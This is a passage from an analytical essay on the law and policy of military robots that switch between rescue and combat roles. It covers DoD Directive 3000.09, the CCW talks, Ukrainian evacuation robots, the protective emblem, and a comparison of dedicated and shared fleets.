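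The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 edition. It sets rules for developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It also covers armed platforms that people operate remotely, but not unarmed rescue boats. Fitting a warhead to a rescue boat therefore brings it under the directive, and removing the warhead takes it out again.

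The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 edition did not require a "human in the loop" either. Senior officials had to approve the development of an autonomous weapon unless an exemption applied. The 2023 edition added a decision flowchart and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

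Its testing rules fit machines with several modes well. After a software change, testers must repeat earlier tests to confirm that the safety features still work. They must also look for new operating states and for changes in which state can follow which. New states need their own tests, and changed transitions may require retesting the whole system. In the invented example, adding a rescue mode to an approved combat boat would create a new state and new transitions, so a careful tester following these rules should have caught the fault.

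The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from its operator.

Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers of the review process and to make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

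#### The pending revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an order, apparently the same one, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That deadline has passed, but no new edition seems to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

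Just Security identifies several gaps that a revision could close. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive also does not make clear how it would classify software agents that plan an operation without being part of any particular weapon.

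Another gap in the directive concerns semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator might send a swarm of drones after a formation of enemy tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks may have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

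### What counts as a new weapon

Switching missions can change a machine's equipment, software or orders, and each change raises the question of whether the machine is now a new weapon. The answers below are interpretations, because neither Article 36 nor the directive was written with such switches in mind.

| Change | New review under Article 36? | Under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| A raft or stretcher on an unarmed boat | No | Outside its scope |
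| Explosives or a gun on the same boat | Yes | In scope; senior approval needed if the boat can choose and attack targets by itself and no exemption applies |
| New detection software on an armed boat | Yes, if it could affect what the boat attacks or spares | Repeated tests, and fresh approval if the system differs substantially from the approved one |
| A new order for a use already reviewed | No; the commander's legal adviser checks it | Normally none |
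| A new order letting software choose targets that a person used to choose | Probably, as a new method of warfare | The weapon may now count as autonomous |

The need for a new review is clearest when the equipment changes. A Corsair with a camera becomes a weapon when it is packed with explosives, so the Navy would have needed to review the armed version before the strike on Bandar Abbas even if it had already approved the boat for surveillance. Nobody has published such a review, but the United States rarely publishes them.

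Most new mission orders do not create a new weapon. A rifle remains the same weapon when a soldier's orders change, and armies could not function if every order needed an Article 36 review. Article 82 of Protocol I instead requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and those advisers can check individual orders.

The last row is the exception, because an order can remove a human decision without altering the machine. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Its software can find, track and attack targets by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The drone is in effect semi-autonomous as long as that practice continues, but a commander who dropped the requirement would turn it into an autonomous weapon without changing its hardware or code.

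Reviewers can prepare for reconfiguration by approving a range of uses instead of a machine. An approval could list the equipment, software version, kinds of target, surroundings and human decisions that the review covered. A commander could then switch freely among the listed combinations, but any other combination would need another review. The mission software could block unlisted combinations, though somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

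### The Geneva talks

For more than ten years, governments have also discussed international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Since 2024 a group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, has worked on a "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

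The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not start those negotiations. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented a mandate for a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

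At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft compromise would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide afterward whether it is binding. Switzerland's government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

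#### Limits on target, place and time

The new mandate sets no limits on what autonomous weapons may attack, where, or for how long. The clearest wording governments have agreed on is in the expert group's non-binding 2023 report, which recommends that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The rolling text, also non-binding, includes the same limits as ways for people to keep control.

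Limits on target type, place and time work much better together than separately, as the scattered tanks show. If the tanks drive at 30 kilometers per hour for 20 minutes, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where the scout saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometers. The drones could attack any tank they met if only the target type were limited, and anything in that area if only the place were. A time limit keeps the area from growing, since after an hour it would be nine times as large.

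Geographic limits are probably the easiest to build into a machine. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone did so in September 2026, but relied on a map that people had drawn. Software can check whether a point is on such a map far more reliably than it can identify a person.

The four swimmers in the invented example were inside the permitted area at a permitted time, so the limits on area and time would not have protected them. A strict limit on target types would have protected them, because it would not have allowed an attack on anything classified as "unknown".

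## Whether one system should do both jobs

Limits on targets can stop a boat from firing at swimmers, but the swimmers and any enemy gunners still have to guess whether it has come to rescue or to fight. Humanitarian organizations deal with this problem by keeping relief apart from fighting. For robots, the same approach would mean using separate machines for rescue and combat.

### The case for separate machines

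The argument has three premises:

- People in need must be able to trust whoever comes to help them.
- Enemy forces must be able to tell a rescuer from an attacker, or they cannot spare it.
- A machine known to do both jobs defeats both conditions.

The ICRC's safety depends on the first two. Its staff work without armed escorts, protective equipment or weapons, according to The Cove's *Can humanitarian action remain principled*. They rely on "perception based security", meaning that fighters leave staff alone because they see them as neutral and therefore harmless. The ICRC also seeks approval for its work from every side, including armed groups. GISF's *Debunkerising Acceptance* (2021) includes an ICRC view that neutrality is an "operational posture" that people often mistake for a moral position.

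Large aid organizations made a similar case in SCHR's joint *Position paper on humanitarian military relations* (2010). They reported that perceived links to the "global war on terror" had made governments and armed groups less willing to accept aid workers, who then had trouble reaching people in need. The organizations know this problem firsthand, though they also have an interest in keeping armies out of aid work.

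An attack in Afghanistan illustrates the third premise. According to the ICRC's *The emblems*, the armed opposition sent ambulances packed with explosives and displaying protective emblems through security cordons, and one such attack on a police training compound in Kandahar killed 12 people on April 7, 2011. Guards who have heard of such an attack have a reason to stop every ambulance. An ICRC official called the attack perfidy and said such acts "undermine the delivery of and access to health care". After the ICRC publicly criticized the attack, an opposition spokesman promised an inquiry and said it would not happen again.

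A navy that openly alternates between rescue and combat is not committing perfidy, but a guard who sees one of its boats approaching has much the same doubt about its purpose as one watching an ambulance in Kandahar.

### What the Oslo Guidelines ask for

The *Oslo Guidelines* (2007) from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, apply these ideas to foreign military help after disasters. They do not bind states and cover only peacetime; separate guidelines cover armed conflict. Under the Oslo Guidelines, UN agencies should request military help only when no comparable civilian alternative can meet a critical need. They should not use forces that people may see as belligerents, or units actively fighting in the affected country or region. Soldiers who deal directly with the public should be unarmed, and armies should preferably keep to work such as transporting supplies and repairing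 roads.

The Guidelines distinguish two kinds of military help. Some forces work full time for UN humanitarian agencies, under those agencies' control, and may use white markings and UN symbols. Others help case by case and stay under their own commander. They are not allowed to display the agencies' emblems and in principle get no special protection beyond what the affected state grants.

The Guidelines therefore don't require a machine to be used only for relief work. A cargo drone from an uninvolved country could fly for a UN agency for a month, unarmed and painted white, and then return to its army. A drone that switched modes between flights could help with relief only case by case, without the markings.

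OCHA also warns that countries may recall their equipment when a more important military mission comes up. This is a practical argument against sharing, regardless of what people think of the machine. A battle creates casualties and a need for ammunition at the same time, so a shared robot may be least available for rescue when the most people need it.

However, the Guidelines make an exception when people face imminent loss of life or acute suffering. UN agencies may then make ad hoc local requests for military help. Even committed supporters of separation would presumably let a warship rescue a drowning person if it were the nearest ship.

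The humanitarian objections are strongest when an organization's access depends on its neutrality. A navy recovering its own pilots does not claim to be neutral, and neither does an army medical service, although the law protects its ambulances. If an army keeps separate machines for rescue, they may be easier to recognize, but they are still not neutral.

### The case for shared machines

Supporters of using one system for both jobs argue that casualties can die waiting for a dedicated rescue machine. *Leveraging Federated Satellite Systems for Unmanned Medical Evacuation on the Battlefield* gives evacuation limits of one hour for life-threatening injuries and four hours for severe injuries that don't immediately threaten life. Euromaidan Press reports that drones in Ukraine keep medics from reaching casualties, and that soldiers die of wounds they would have survived in earlier wars. *Palliative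 and end-of-life care on the battlefield*, a 2026 review, cites estimates of 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers wounded and 70,000 killed in just over two years of fighting.

Reserving only a few machines for rescue can add a lot of delay. If machines are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is proportional to 1/√d, where d is their density. With one machine in 20 reserved for rescue, the nearest rescue machine is on average √20, or about 4.5, times as far away as the nearest machine of any kind. If the nearest machine of any kind is 20 minutes away, the nearest rescue machine is about 90 minutes away. Commanders can narrow the gap by stationing rescue machines where they expect casualties, but off Oman they had not expected to need one, and they sent the closest boat.

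A larger pool also allows more attempts. One Ukrainian officer said ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, according to Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. If the attempts are independent, one robot has a 20 percent chance of getting there, and at least one of seven has a 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 percent, chance. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, more than a unit with only two rescue robots could have sent, before the seventh completed a 64-kilometer mission and brought him back alive.

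Losses can be much lower. A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one of them through operator error.

Most robots are not evacuating anyone at a given moment. Kohanets, in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*, reports that the corps carried out more than 18,000 robot missions in its first year, moving 4,500 tons of cargo and more than 600 wounded soldiers. Even if every casualty needed a separate trip, evacuations would account for about one mission in 30. A dedicated evacuation fleet large enough for the worst days would sit idle on most others.

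Ukrainian commanders describe this shared use as doctrine rather than improvisation, according to Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting personnel casualties by up to 30 percent. That figure covers robotic platforms generally, including those that carry supplies in place of soldiers, so it does not measure how many wounded people evacuation robots save. A comparison of survival rates among wounded people evacuated by shared and dedicated machines would be much more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

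#### Is cost the obstacle?

Armored medical vehicles are scarce in Ukraine, but small robots are easier to get. Military Times reports that the defense ministry contracted for 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026 and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced production of 50,000 for the year. Rego cites a price of about $34,000 for a robot used in evacuation. At that price, setting aside 1 percent of the year's production would give the army 500 robots for about $17 million.

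The number of trained people may limit evacuations more than the number of robots. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes a team that includes a specialist to plan the mission, a medic in contact with the casualty, operators watching the radio link, and engineers on call. A robot reserved for evacuation can't help casualties while its operators are busy elsewhere.

### Do people trust a machine that also fights?

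On April 25, 2026, a robot caught up with a 77-year-old woman who had walked for hours through contested ground near Lyman. An operator had written "Grandma, get on!" on a blanket draped over the robot, which carried her out. Military Times reports that the same unit uses robots to carry ammunition and wounded soldiers.

People have also trusted machines they knew could kill them. A lot of footage shows Russian soldiers surrendering to flying drones, and 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* describes a reported surrender to ground robots.

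These cases show that the premise about trust is too strong if it means nobody will accept help from a dual-use machine. But the woman was in great danger and the message was in her own language, and a surrendering soldier may expect to die otherwise. Someone who can hide or wait has more choice, and people who stay hidden do not appear in the footage. Enemy wounded have the most reason to hide. This matters because Rego argues that robots weaken the usual excuse for leaving them behind, since a commander now risks about $35,000 of equipment, rather than the lives of four medics, to save one enemy.

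Being recognizable as a rescuer can also cause problems. In *The Red Cross as a target*, the German military writers v. Uslar and van Schewick call the emblem a "magnet for requests for help" because Afghan civilians often asked German medical teams for treatment that the teams could not provide. A robot with room for only one stretcher would have to refuse even more requests.

### Does separation make rescuers safer?

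Dedicated machines are safer only if enemies spare them, and in Ukraine clear markings have often failed to protect rescuers. On September 15, 2025, a drone struck a clearly marked Red Cross vehicle in the Kherson region and injured two staff members, according to the Ukrainian Red Cross (2025). In July 2026 a first-person-view (FPV) drone destroyed another in Vilniansk while volunteers were giving first aid nearby, the Ukrainian Red Cross reported. A pilot steers an FPV drone by watching its camera feed, so a mistake is less likely, though poor video can still cause one. CIR's *Footage reveals Russian drone strike on marked medical convoy* verified another case from April 2025.

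Medics on both sides of the war in Ukraine now avoid displaying the red cross. The Sunday Post's *Russian forces deliberately target Ukraine medical staff* quotes the medical charity Medics4Ukraine, which said Ukrainian medics were removing red crosses to avoid deliberate attacks. A Russian military doctor told the Russian state news agency TASS that Russian evacuation vehicles also go unmarked because the cross draws Ukrainian fire. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Инструктор рассказал, как ВСУ пытались атаковать машину с ранеными бойцами ВС РФ* (2026), a Russian medic said drones had twice tried to destroy his evacuation vehicle. Each Russian account comes from a single witness in state media, so the two are weak evidence of deliberate Ukrainian attacks. Together with the Ukrainian report, however, they suggest that neither side's medics expect the emblem to protect them.

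Ukraine has largely given up on medical aircraft near the front for a similar reason. *Management of thoracoabdominal gunshot injuries by using minimally invasive surgery* explains that Russian missiles would very probably shoot the aircraft down. Surgeons therefore move patients by road and have brought specialized equipment to hospitals 20 to 40 kilometers from the fighting.

#### Hiding the emblem in Afghanistan

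The practice predates the war in Ukraine. According to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Military Manual* (2016), Danish forces in Afghanistan for a time recommended that their medical personnel not display the emblem, because the Taliban had apparently attacked medical vehicles and personnel directly several times. The Danes judged that camouflage would protect medics and patients better.

This was an exception to the rule that Danish medical personnel must wear the emblem, and only a commander at battalion level or above may exempt them. V. Uslar and van Schewick report that American medics also went without the emblem in Afghanistan and Iraq. They argue that a bright red cross on a camouflaged vehicle makes tactical sense only if each side can expect the other to respect it.

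A simple model shows when marking a vehicle makes it safer. Let *r* be the share of enemy units that respect the emblem and never attack a marked vehicle. Let *m* be the chance that one of the other units attacks a marked vehicle on a given trip, and *u* the chance that any unit attacks an unmarked one. Marking reduces the risk if

(1 − *r*)*m* < *u*.

If *u* is 20 percent and *m* is 40 percent, marking helps only if more than half of enemy units respect the emblem. If the enemy attacks everything it sees, *m* and *u* are about equal, and marking helps as long as some units respect the emblem. The value of marking therefore depends on whether the enemy hunts medics or fires at all movement. A bright marking can also raise *m* by making the vehicle easier to spot.

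Hiding the emblem does not make medics safe either. A Ukrainian medic told VICE that Russian forces had learned to expect medical cars after heavy shelling and could hit them with artillery. An evacuation robot that always takes the same route after a bombardment would reveal its purpose in the same way.

#### Attacks on evacuation robots

Russian forces attack robots carrying out evacuations. On one mission, they used about 15 FPV drones and artillery against a single robot crossing open ground, according to Euromaidan Press. One of the first major robot evacuations took about four robots to bring out one soldier. But Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company in a Ukrainian medical battalion, said Russian forces try to strike anything that moves, and that it would be inaccurate to describe them as systematically hunting ground robots.

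These attacks don't clearly show that separation fails. A robot that also carries ammunition may be a lawful target even with a casualty aboard. An attack on a robot that does only medical work could mean that the enemy ignores the law, or that the drone pilot mistook it for a supply robot.

The strikes on marked Red Cross vehicles are better evidence against relying on separation, because those vehicles were recognizable as humanitarian. But the strikes don't show what share of the marked vehicles seen by Russian drone pilots were attacked, because there is no count of those the pilots spared. They also don't show how many more attacks there would be if everyone stopped using the emblem. The Danish case concerned people and crewed vehicles facing an insurgency, and the manual gives no figures on whether hiding the emblem worked.

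Hiding the emblem also weakens the evidence of an attack. CIR notes that attacks on evacuation vehicles are usually hard to verify because volunteers often use unmarked ones. An enemy that hits an unmarked vehicle can more easily claim it was a mistake, and some of those claims will be true.

### Four policies

An army could keep dedicated rescue machines or share machines between rescue and combat in one of three ways. Under the software-modes policy in the comparison below, the army claims medical protection for a machine whenever it is in rescue mode.

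| Policy | Premise it accepts | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | Trust and recognition matter, and enough enemies will spare a rescuer | Casualties who wait longer; medics and patients if the enemy targets the emblem |
| Shared machines with slow physical changes | Recognition matters, but a machine's past does not | Casualties who need help during a conversion |
| Shared machines with software modes | Correct behavior is enough, even if outsiders cannot see the mode | Casualties aboard, enemy soldiers who hold their fire, and other medical services |
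| Shared machines with no claim to protection | Speed and numbers save more people than legal status would | Casualties aboard, because the enemy may lawfully attack the machine |

Dedicated machines suit neutral aid work and places where the enemy can see markings and has some reason to respect them. They must still be kept to their humanitarian role. The Danish Ministry of Defence gives the example of a medical vehicle parked on a ridge, where radio reception is good. If the crew lets a combat unit use the vehicle to relay observations to a command post, that is an act harmful to the enemy. A rescue robot whose radio relays a supply robot's signals could have a similar problem.

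Slow physical changes could include removing a weapon mount, fitting a stretcher frame and attaching large panels with the emblem. If a conversion takes six hours, nobody can do it during a one-hour emergency, so on any given day the fleet works much like a dedicated one. Unlike with a dedicated fleet, though, a commander can convert more robots before an expected battle. The changes must be visible from a distance to help the enemy recognize the robot as medical.

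Denmark's manual supports changing roles slowly. In its example, an armored personnel carrier breaks down, and six infantrymen need a ride in a medical vehicle. Covering the emblem to carry them would be an unlawful ad hoc conversion, but making the vehicle an infantry carrier as part of a wider logistics reorganization would be lawful. Protocol I sets no minimum period for temporary medical transports, so other states may allow faster changes between missions. But an army that switches its systems between roles whenever convenient will have trouble persuading anyone that its medical assignments are real.

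Switching a robot into a rescue mode in software is the fastest way to claim protection, but probably the worst. An enemy cannot see which mode a robot is in, so rescue mode has little practical benefit for an unmarked robot. If the robot displays a removable or electronic emblem, one mistaken switch could lead enemy soldiers to distrust ambulances in general. Supervision is also weak. Gillard's study for Chatham House reports that a 2024 expert consultation found most states had not clearly identified who authorizes the emblem and who supervises its use in conflict. Frequent switching would require much more authorization and supervision.

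Using shared machines without claiming protection is more candid and leaves the army free to defend the evacuation by force. A Ukrainian soldier told Small Wars Journal that evacuations need distraction maneuvers, artillery support and drones to get the wounded out as safely as possible. However, the enemy may lawfully fire at a machine carrying a helpless person, who may have had no say in the choice. Where possible, the medic in radio contact should tell the casualty what kind of robot is coming and how dangerous the trip is likely to be.

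For frontline evacuation against an enemy that fires at anything that moves, this last policy seems best, because a protected vehicle may never come. The machine still needs a rescue mode to control its behavior, but the army should not use that mode to claim protection. For aid work, hospital transfers and other missions where trust or markings can still help, dedicated machines are worth the extra cost. An army that uses both should make them look different, so that the enemy can tell its rescue machines from its supply robots.
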